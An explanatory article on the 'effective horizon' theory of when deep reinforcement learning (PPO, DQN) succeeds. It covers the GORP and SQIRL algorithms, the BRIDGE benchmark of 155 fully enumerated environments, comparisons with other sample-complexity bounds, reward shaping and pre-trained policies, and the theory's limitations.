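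A large $\Delta^1$ does not help if it favours the wrong action. If the first state's continuations earned 0.5 and the rare continuation earned 1, random trials would favour the first action by a wide margin even though that action is suboptimal. The theorem rules this out by requiring $k$-QVI-solvability. Bounds based on suboptimality gaps need no such condition because $Q^*$ always ranks the best action first.

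### Sparse, dense and delayed rewards

Laidlaw and colleagues work through three simple problems, each with one best sequence of actions. The numbers here are for 2 actions and 50 steps.

With sparse rewards, only the complete best sequence of actions earns any reward. At the first step, the right action has $Q^1 = \Delta^1 = 2^{-49}$, and $V^* = 1$, so the ratio in the theorem is $2^{49}$. Ignoring logarithmic terms, the bound on the effective horizon is 50, which is the length of the full episode.

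With dense rewards, each correct action earns 1 until the first mistake, after which the learner earns nothing. $Q^1$ is at most 2 at the first step, $V^*$ is 50 and $\Delta^1$ is at least 1, so the ratio is about 100. The theorem then gives an effective horizon of at most 12.6, or about 16 million steps. But the effective horizon is exactly 1, and GORP needs 5,000 steps. One trial per action is enough, because a trial always earns nothing more after a wrong action and at least 1 after a right one.

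If the same rewards arrive only at the end of the episode, the effective horizon is still 1, because each trial runs to the last step and its return includes the delayed rewards. The planning window rises to 50, and the bound based on it rises to about $3\times10^{18}$ steps.

A single reward at a goal doesn't always mean a long effective horizon. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, any action from which the goal is still reachable has a positive $Q^1$, and every other action has a value of zero. Such a problem is always 1-QVI-solvable, and GORP only has to reach the goal once in each round. If random play reaches it with probability at least $p$ after any action that leaves it reachable, then

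$$H_{\mathrm{eff}}\;\le\;1+\log_A\frac{\log(2H)}{p}.$$

In the combination lock, $p$ is $A^{-(H-1)}$, so the bound is again about $H$. In a small empty grid world with 3 actions and 100 steps, $p$ is about 1/729 and the bound is 8.5.

### Freeway

In Freeway the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Laidlaw and colleagues let the learner choose among three actions twice per second for 25 seconds, or 50 steps. This problem is 1-QVI-solvable. The theorem's ratio is largest at a state in step 10, which gives $H_{\mathrm{eff}}\le10.2$. This bound corresponds to about 24,500 trials for each action and about 180 million steps in total.

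They also computed a sharper bound of 8.1 by tracking GORP's chance of error from state to state. The theorem assumes GORP faces the hardest state on any optimal path, but GORP may almost never reach that state. The table compares the bounds for this problem, which has 34,000 states.

| Basis of the bound | Value | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case, $HA^H/2$ | $H=50$ | $2\times10^{25}$ |
| Planning window, $H^2A^W$ | $W=44$ | $2\times10^{24}$ |
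| Covering length, $HL$ | $L\le6\times10^{21}$ | $3\times10^{23}$ |
| Effective horizon, from the theorem | 10.2 | 180 million |
| Effective horizon, sharper bound | 8.1 | 18 million |
| Optimistic learner (R-max), $SAH$ | $S=34{,}000$ | 5 million |
| Measured for PPO and for DQN | | under 1.5 million |

The covering length improves on the worst case by a factor of about 60 and the planning window by a factor of about 7, which is too little to be useful in practice. The effective-horizon bounds are too large by factors of at least 120 and 12, but they correctly imply that random exploration can solve the problem in a realistic time. The R-max bound is even closer, but it applies only to an optimistic learner and would be the same if the rewards in Freeway were so sparse that PPO and DQN never found them.

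### From GORP to PPO and DQN

The effective horizon is by definition a property of GORP's performance, so it is not obvious that it should apply to other algorithms. Laidlaw and colleagues narrow the distance with two variants:

- PG-GORP resembles PPO. It plays episodes with its current policy, estimates from the returns how the probability of each action at step $i$ should change, and then puts all the probability on the action with the highest estimate. If the problem is 1-QVI-solvable and the policy starts out uniformly random, the theorem's bound on GORP's steps holds for PG-GORP with an extra factor of 2.
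- FQI-GORP resembles DQN. It fits value estimates to its data by regression, working backwards from the end of the search. Its bound has an extra factor of 4, provided the number of steps isn't very small.

Both bounds grow if the initial policy neglects some actions, by an amount that depends on the smallest probability it gives to any action.

No other algorithm can do much better than GORP on every problem with a given effective horizon. For any learner, there is a problem with effective horizon at most $H_{\mathrm{eff}}$ on which it needs at least about

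$$\frac{H^2A^{H_{\mathrm{eff}}}}{2H_{\mathrm{eff}}}$$

steps. The construction is a tree with one best sequence that earns 1 every $H_{\mathrm{eff}}$ steps, so the learner has to solve a series of small hidden-reward problems one after another. With 3 actions, 50 steps and an effective horizon of 10, that takes at least 7 million steps, and GORP needs at most 150 million. As in the worst-case argument, the tree has a separate state for every sequence, so this doesn't rule out faster learning on problems with few states.

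These theorems do not cover PPO and DQN. PG-GORP and FQI-GORP fix the plan one step at a time and evaluate each action by following the initial policy for the rest of the episode. PPO and DQN update their behaviour at all steps at once, and their neural networks generalize across similar states. Whether the effective horizon predicts their performance therefore has to be tested experimentally.

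## How well the bounds predict deep reinforcement learning

Testing the effective horizon on PPO and DQN requires comparing the number of steps the algorithm needed on each problem with the value of the bound. Training gives the number of steps in a few hours. The bound is harder to compute because it depends on quantities such as $Q^*$ and $Q^1$, and calculating these requires a complete list of states, transitions and rewards. For many benchmark games, nobody knew even the number of states.

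### 155 problems with every state listed

Laidlaw and colleagues built a data set, BRIDGE, that provides this list for 155 deterministic problems. Of these, 67 come from Atari games, 55 from Procgen (a benchmark of 16 games with randomly generated levels) and 33 from MiniGrid (a collection of small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles). The problems have from about twenty to tens of millions of states, 3 to 18 actions, and 10 to 200 steps per episode.

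The program that lists the states sets the game to a known state, takes an action it has not yet tried there, records the reward and the next state, and queues any new state. It stops when no untried action is left. A saved state of the Atari simulator takes about 10 kilobytes, so 100 million would fill a terabyte, and the states had to be compressed heavily. The program then merges states that show the same screen, give the same rewards and lead to the same next states. The Bellman equations give $Q^*$ from the finished table. Replacing the maximum over actions with an average in the same backward calculation gives $Q^1$, the value of taking an action and then playing at random.

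Laidlaw and colleagues shortened the games to keep the tables manageable. In most of the Atari problems the learner acts twice per second, and the episode ends after 5 to 100 seconds or when the player loses a life. They dropped every version with more than 100 million states, which excluded some games altogether.

They ran PPO and DQN on each problem for five million steps, with five random seeds and two values of the most sensitive setting. A run succeeded if the algorithm earned the highest possible reward in an evaluation episode or, for PPO, in most training episodes. The measured time is the median over seeds for the better of the two values. PPO solved 95 problems, DQN solved 117, and both solved 93.

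### Acting greedily on random play

The theory came from a pattern in these tables. In 104 of the 155 problems, always taking the action with the highest $Q^1$ is optimal.

| | PPO solves it | PPO does not |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy play on $Q^1$ is optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Greedy play on $Q^1$ is not optimal | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77% of the problems with this property and 29% of the others. Of the 95 problems that PPO solved, 80 have it.

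All 33 MiniGrid problems are 1-QVI-solvable by construction, because any problem whose only reward is for reaching a goal has this property. The result is therefore informative only for the Atari and Procgen problems, where 71 of 122 (58%) are 1-QVI-solvable.

A problem can be hard even when $Q^1$, the action values of the random policy, ranks the actions correctly. This is true of a 15-step version of Montezuma's Revenge, which neither PPO nor DQN solved. Random play almost never reaches the reward there, so the differences between the action values are too small to measure. The effective horizon accounts for these small differences. It is at most 8.2 for this problem, which with 18 actions corresponds to about 4 trillion steps.

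The property is not necessary either, since PPO solved some problems without it. In those problems, looking a few steps ahead before switching to random play was usually enough to find the best action.

### Five bounds against measured learning times

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the bound $H^2A^{H_{\mathrm{eff}}}$ with the four other bounds in the Freeway example: worst case, covering length, planning window, and the optimistic learner R-max. They computed the effective horizon with the sharper method that gave 8.1 for Freeway. For each search depth $k$, a program looks for the smallest number of trials $m$ at which it can prove that GORP fails less than half the time. Working backwards from the last step, the program counts a wrong action as certain failure and gives a right action the failure probability of the state it leads to. It uses several concentration inequalities to bound the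 probability that GORP chooses each action, and keeps whichever gives the lowest failure probability.

For a small empty grid with 3 actions and 100 steps, the theorem about single-goal problems gives an effective horizon of 8.5, or about 115 million steps. The sharper calculation gives an effective horizon of 1.6, or about 60,000 steps.

They scored each bound in four ways. Rank correlation measures how well the bound orders problems from easy to hard, and the median ratio measures how accurate its size is. Both use solved problems only. The other two scores measure how well the bound predicts whether the algorithm solves a problem within five million steps. The separation score is the probability that the bound is smaller for a randomly chosen solved problem than for a randomly chosen unsolved one, so guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy is the share of problems that the best single cut-off on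 the bound classifies correctly. Each cell gives the result for PPO and then for DQN.

| Bound | Rank correlation | Median ratio | Separation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 / 0.15 | 72 billion / 55 billion | 0.57 / 0.67 | 63% / 76% |
| Covering length | 0.35 / 0.27 | 6.3 million / 3.9 million | 0.78 / 0.86 | 72% / 85% |
| Planning window | 0.69 / 0.58 | 110,000 / 80,000 | 0.78 / 0.88 | 75% / 85% |
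| Optimistic learner | 0.26 / 0.31 | 20 / 31 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 67% / 77% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 / 0.74 | 31 / 67 | 0.92 / 0.92 | 86% / 86% |

The effective horizon has the highest rank correlation and the best separation for both algorithms. The accuracies are less impressive than they look, because predicting that every problem is solved would be right for 61% of the problems with PPO and 75% with DQN. The worst-case bound improves on that baseline by almost nothing. For DQN, the covering length and the planning window classify almost as well as the effective horizon. The effective horizon's clear advantage is that it orders the problems well and is also roughly the right size, whereas the planning window orders them fairly well but is typically about 100,000 times too large.

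One way to gauge how high these scores could go is to use DQN's measured times to predict PPO's. The rank correlation is 0.77, slightly below the effective horizon's 0.81, though DQN's and PPO's times typically differ by a factor of only 2.3.

GORP's measured times have a rank correlation of 0.79 with PPO's and a median ratio of 7.3, so much of the bound's error in size comes from overestimating how long GORP takes. But the measured times separate the problems PPO solves from the rest less well than the calculated bound does (0.77 against 0.92). The bound's success may therefore partly come from something other than its accuracy about GORP.

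### Close in size, poor at ranking

The bound for the optimistic learner is $SAH$, the number of steps R-max needs to try every action in every state. It is closer to the measured times than the effective-horizon bound is, but it ranks the problems hardly better than the worst-case bound does. Individual problems in the table show why, with the measured steps in the last two columns.

| Problem | Optimistic learner | Effective horizon | PPO | DQN |
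|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumper, an easy level, 20 steps | 21.5 million | 3,600 | 224 | 20 |
| Fruitbot, a hard level, 40 steps | 223,000 | $10^{21}$ | over 5 million | over 5 million |
| Freeway, 70 steps | 14.7 million | 111 million | 1.1 million | 185,000 |
| Freeway, 100 steps | 45.4 million | $3\times10^{30}$ | over 5 million | over 5 million |
| Pong, 30 steps | 361,000 | 4.7 billion | 141,000 | 97,000 |
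| Road Runner, 10 steps | 4.3 billion | $3\times10^{14}$ | 81,000 | 132,000 |

The Jumper level has 120,000 states, so R-max would explore for a long time, but good behaviour is so easy to stumble on that DQN found it in its first episode. Neither algorithm solved the Fruitbot level, which has only 620 states. The $SAH$ bound still rates Jumper a hundred times harder than Fruitbot, because it ignores whether random actions lead to the reward. The bound is close in size to actual learning times mostly because the product of states, actions and steps per episode tends to fall in the same broad range as the learning times of problems that take less than five million steps.

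Freeway shows the same thing within one game. Lengthening the episode from 70 to 100 steps triples $SAH$. The effective horizon rises from 9.1 to 55.4, and both algorithms stop finding the best policy.

The effective-horizon bound fails badly in the last two rows. For Road Runner it exceeds the worst-case bound of $2\times10^{13}$ steps, but GORP needed only about 2 million, so the problem's effective horizon is small and the calculation overestimates it. The bound fails differently for Pong, where GORP itself needed 84 million steps, 600 times as many as PPO.

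Laidlaw and colleagues did not test the bounds based on variance or on suboptimality gaps. Variance bounds would add little here, because in deterministic problems they depend mainly on size, as $SAH$ does. Gap-dependent bounds would differ between problems of the same size, and the gaps can be calculated from the tables published as *BRIDGE* (2023). But these bounds apply to optimistic learners, and the combination lock shows that random exploration can still fail on a problem with large gaps. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out the myopic exploration gap because it is hard to calculate.

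### Reward shaping and pre-trained policies

A useful theory should also predict the effect of changing the problem or the starting point. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this with reward shaping on MiniGrid. They made 77 shaped versions of the 33 problems, using three potentials: the negative distance to the goal, the number of open doors, and the number of objects picked up so far. Each step from $s$ to $s'$ earns an extra reward of $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is the potential. With the distance potential, for example, moving one square closer to the goal earns an extra 1.

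The extra rewards from any step to the end of the episode add up to the potential of the last state minus that of the state at that step. All of GORP's trials in a given round begin in the same state, so shaping affects its choice only through the last state. With shaping, a trial that ends two squares from the goal scores higher than one that ends five squares away, although neither reached it. If the potential were zero at the end of every episode, shaping would leave the effective horizon unchanged.

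For each bound, they compared the predicted change in learning time with the measured change. Each cell again gives the PPO result, then the DQN result.

| Bound | Rank correlation | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 0.48 / 0.35 | 2.4 / 12 |
| Planning window | 0.20 / 0.70 | 2.1 / 12 |
| The other three | 0 / 0 | 1.3 / 1.9 |

For PPO, the effective horizon ranks the changes best. For DQN, the planning window does much better, with a correlation of 0.70 against 0.35 for the effective horizon. This may be because the planning window measures how soon the informative rewards arrive. DQN learns from one reward at a time plus its own estimate of the next state's value, so an immediate reward helps it directly.

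The bottom row, on reward shaping, is the least encouraging. Worst-case, covering-length and optimistic bounds do not depend on rewards, so they predict that shaping changes nothing. That prediction was closer to the size of the actual change than either of the others. In half of the tests, shaping changed PPO's learning time by a factor of less than 1.3. The effects were small partly because the test included only problems that the algorithm solved both with and without shaping. This excluded the cases that matter most in practice, where shaping makes an unsolvable problem solvable. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the effective horizon as accurate here, which overstates these results.

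In the other experiment, PPO started from a pre-trained policy. The Atari policy had been trained to imitate recordings of human players, and the Procgen policy had been trained with PPO on 500 other levels. Both kinds of training rewarded some randomness, so that the policy would give every action some probability. The effective horizon extends to this case because GORP can finish its trials with the pre-trained policy instead of random actions. If that policy often reaches the reward, the right action is easier to recognize and the effective horizon shrinks.

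Laidlaw and colleagues report that the effective horizon accurately predicted the change in learning time on 82 problems. The covering length was far off, as its definition implies, because a policy that plays well avoids most states and so takes longer to cover them all. The covering length does not depend on the rewards, and the other three bounds do not depend on the starting policy, so only the effective horizon could explain the effects of both techniques.

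### Problems with random transitions

GORP memorizes a list of actions, so it works only if the same actions always lead to the same states. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) removed this restriction.

They first tested whether the pattern in BRIDGE survives randomness, using "sticky-action" versions of the games, in which the environment repeats the learner's previous action with probability 25% at each step, whatever the learner chooses. More than half of the sticky-action problems are approximately 1-QVI-solvable, meaning that greedy play on $Q^1$ covers at least 95% of the gap between the lowest and highest possible returns. Many of the others need between two and five steps of lookahead. PPO was again much more likely to solve problems that need little lookahead.

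Their definition of the effective horizon no longer refers to GORP. With total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, let $\Delta_k$ be the smallest difference, over all steps and states, between the highest $Q^k$ and the next highest. If the problem is $k$-QVI-solvable, then

$$\bar H_k=k+\log_A\frac{1}{\Delta_k^2},$$

and the stochastic effective horizon is the smallest $\bar H_k$ over all $k$. With 3 actions and $k=1$, it is at most 5.2 if the smallest difference is 0.1 and at most 9.4 if it is 0.01. In deterministic problems it is an upper limit on the original effective horizon, up to a logarithmic term.

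Their algorithm, SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning), replaces GORP's averages with regression. It learns the policy one step at a time, starting with $i=1$:

1. It plays $m$ episodes, using the policy it has already learned before step $i$ and random actions from then on.
2. It fits a function, such as a neural network, that predicts the remaining reward from the state and action at step $i+k-1$. This is an estimate of $Q^1$.
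3. It works back to step $i$. At each earlier step it fits a new function to the immediate reward plus the highest value that the next step's function predicts.
4. At step $i$, the policy takes the action with the highest fitted value.

With $k=1$ there is nothing to do in step 3, and SQIRL simply fits one function and acts greedily on it.

This design helps because exploration does not depend on the function being fitted. Optimistic algorithms must pass their bonuses through the function approximator, so their guarantees cover only highly structured problems. In SQIRL, each batch of data consists of independent episodes from a fixed policy, and the proof requires only that the regression predicts well on new data of the same kind. Neural networks do this well in practice. The guarantee also covers least-squares regression with linear functions and many other function classes.

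The number of steps in the resulting bound grows exponentially only with the stochastic effective horizon, and also grows with the complexity of the functions. Random play produces a particular sequence of $k$ actions about once in $A^k$ episodes, and telling apart two values that differ by $\Delta_k$ takes about $1/\Delta_k^2$ observations. The exponential term is the product of these, $A^k/\Delta_k^2 = A^{\bar H_k}$.

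In this definition, $\Delta_k$ is the smallest difference in any state, whereas the deterministic version counted only states on optimal paths. One nearly tied choice in a region that no sensible policy visits can therefore make the bound very large. The gap-dependent bound for StrongEuler has the same weakness. The theory also assumes exact $k$-QVI-solvability, but the check on the sticky-action problems allowed a loss of 5%.

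The SQIRL experiments compare learning algorithms, which gives only indirect evidence about the bound. On more than 150 sticky-action problems, SQIRL with neural networks found an optimal policy for 85% of the problems that both PPO and DQN solved, and for none that both failed to solve. Its results were about as similar to those of PPO and DQN as theirs were to each other.

This is good evidence that shallow lookahead on random play is enough for most of what deep reinforcement learning solves on these benchmarks. On the remaining 15% of problems, PPO and DQN do something that SQIRL can't. They probably explore with a policy that improves at every step of the episode, so later steps stop being random long before SQIRL would reach them.

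### The same assumption in goal-conditioned models

Acting greedily on $Q^1$ means choosing as if all later choices will be random, even though the learner will choose well later too. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2026) studies the same mistake in a different setting, where a model trained to predict an agent's next action is used as a policy by conditioning on the episode ending in success.

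Their example is a mountain race with two choices. The ridge trail forks, and one branch leads quickly to the finish while the other ends in a chasm. The forest trail also forks, but both branches reach the finish slowly, and a slow finish counts as a success with probability 3/4. The model's training data contain each choice equally often.

In the data, half of the episodes on the ridge succeed, as do three quarters of those in the forest. The conditioned model therefore takes the ridge with probability 40%. But if it reached the fork on the ridge, it would never choose the chasm, since no successful episode goes there. The ridge is the better choice, and the model undervalues it because its probabilities are based on the later choices in the training data, not the ones it would make itself. Karwowski and Douglas call this incoherence. They measure it by the KL divergence between the policy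 and the one obtained by conditioning on the policy's own future returns.

In the terminology of the effective horizon, the race is not 1-QVI-solvable. $Q^1$ gives the forest a value of 3/4 and the ridge 1/2, so the greedy policy wrongly takes the forest. One more step of lookahead raises the ridge's value to 1, and the greedy policy then takes the ridge.

Retraining the model on its own actions also reduces incoherence and raises the return, as Karwowski and Douglas prove. In the race, if each round conditions on success again, the odds of choosing the ridge rise by a factor of 4/3 per round, so the probability is 47% after the second round and about 90% after the tenth. Karwowski and Douglas also describe an iterative procedure that reaches a fully coherent policy in at most $H$ rounds, where $H$ is the number of steps in the episode, just as $H$ steps of lookahead always suffice for optimal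 play. Their link to the effective horizon is theoretical, and they don't test whether the effective horizon predicts how long a model needs to learn.

### Objections

Laidlaw and colleagues noticed the pattern in BRIDGE, built a measure around it, and evaluated the measure on the same problems. Many of those problems are also similar to one another. Four games (Atlantis, Breakout, Freeway and Pong) supply 28 of the 67 Atari problems, at different episode lengths, and the sticky-action problems are modified copies of the same set.

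Laidlaw and colleagues did not fit the effective horizon to the learning times. It follows from a definition, so the correlation could have been low. Outside BRIDGE, they also ran GORP, PPO and DQN on deterministic versions of seven Atari games with episodes of up to 27,000 steps, or 30 minutes of play. GORP, which looked only one step ahead before playing at random, beat both other algorithms in two games and at least one of them in three more. This supports the idea that much of what PPO and DQN achieve requires little lookahead. It is weaker evidence than the main test, because they tuned GORP's number of trials for each game, and no one can calculate the effective horizon for games of this length.

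**The episodes are short, and an algorithm succeeds only if it plays perfectly.** The effective horizon can change abruptly depending on where an episode is cut off. In Freeway it is 9.1 for 70-step episodes, 55.4 for 100 steps and 30.3 for 200. In Breakout it rises from 4 for 10 steps to 115 for 200, and neither PPO nor DQN solved any version with episodes of 30 steps or more.

Yet Breakout is one of the games that made DQN famous. The discrepancy probably comes from the standard of success. BRIDGE counts an agent as failing even if it earns all but one of the available points, a score that would please a practitioner. The results therefore show that the effective horizon predicts when deep reinforcement learning finds a perfect policy. They leave mostly open whether it also predicts scores, which are what practitioners usually report.

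**Calculating the bound takes more computation than training.** Building and analysing the largest tables took up to five days, with as many as 128 processor threads and 500 gigabytes of memory. Training PPO or DQN for five million steps took between two and eight hours, so running PPO is the quicker way to find out whether it will solve a problem. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the effective horizon is hard to calculate without the full table, and present it as a way to understand why learning succeeds. The computation matters less for that purpose, because a person can often judge roughly whether random play would do better after a good action than after a bad one.

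Every bound in the comparison depends only on the problem, so it can't predict a failure caused by the algorithm's settings. According to the notes published with the *effective horizon* code, deep reinforcement learning generally failed on the sticky-action MiniGrid problems unless rewards were discounted by 1% per step. That setting changes the outcome of training even though it hardly changes the problems or their optimal play.

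**The effective horizon ignores generalization.** In 30-step Pong, where the player has to return the ball several times, the bound is about 5 billion steps, but PPO and DQN needed fewer than 150,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that the networks learn to hit the ball once and reuse the skill in later rounds, while GORP learns what to do at each step from scratch. SQIRL closes part of this gap because its networks carry over what they learn between similar states. But it fits separate functions for each step of the episode, so learning to hit the ball at step 5 doesn't help it at step 20.
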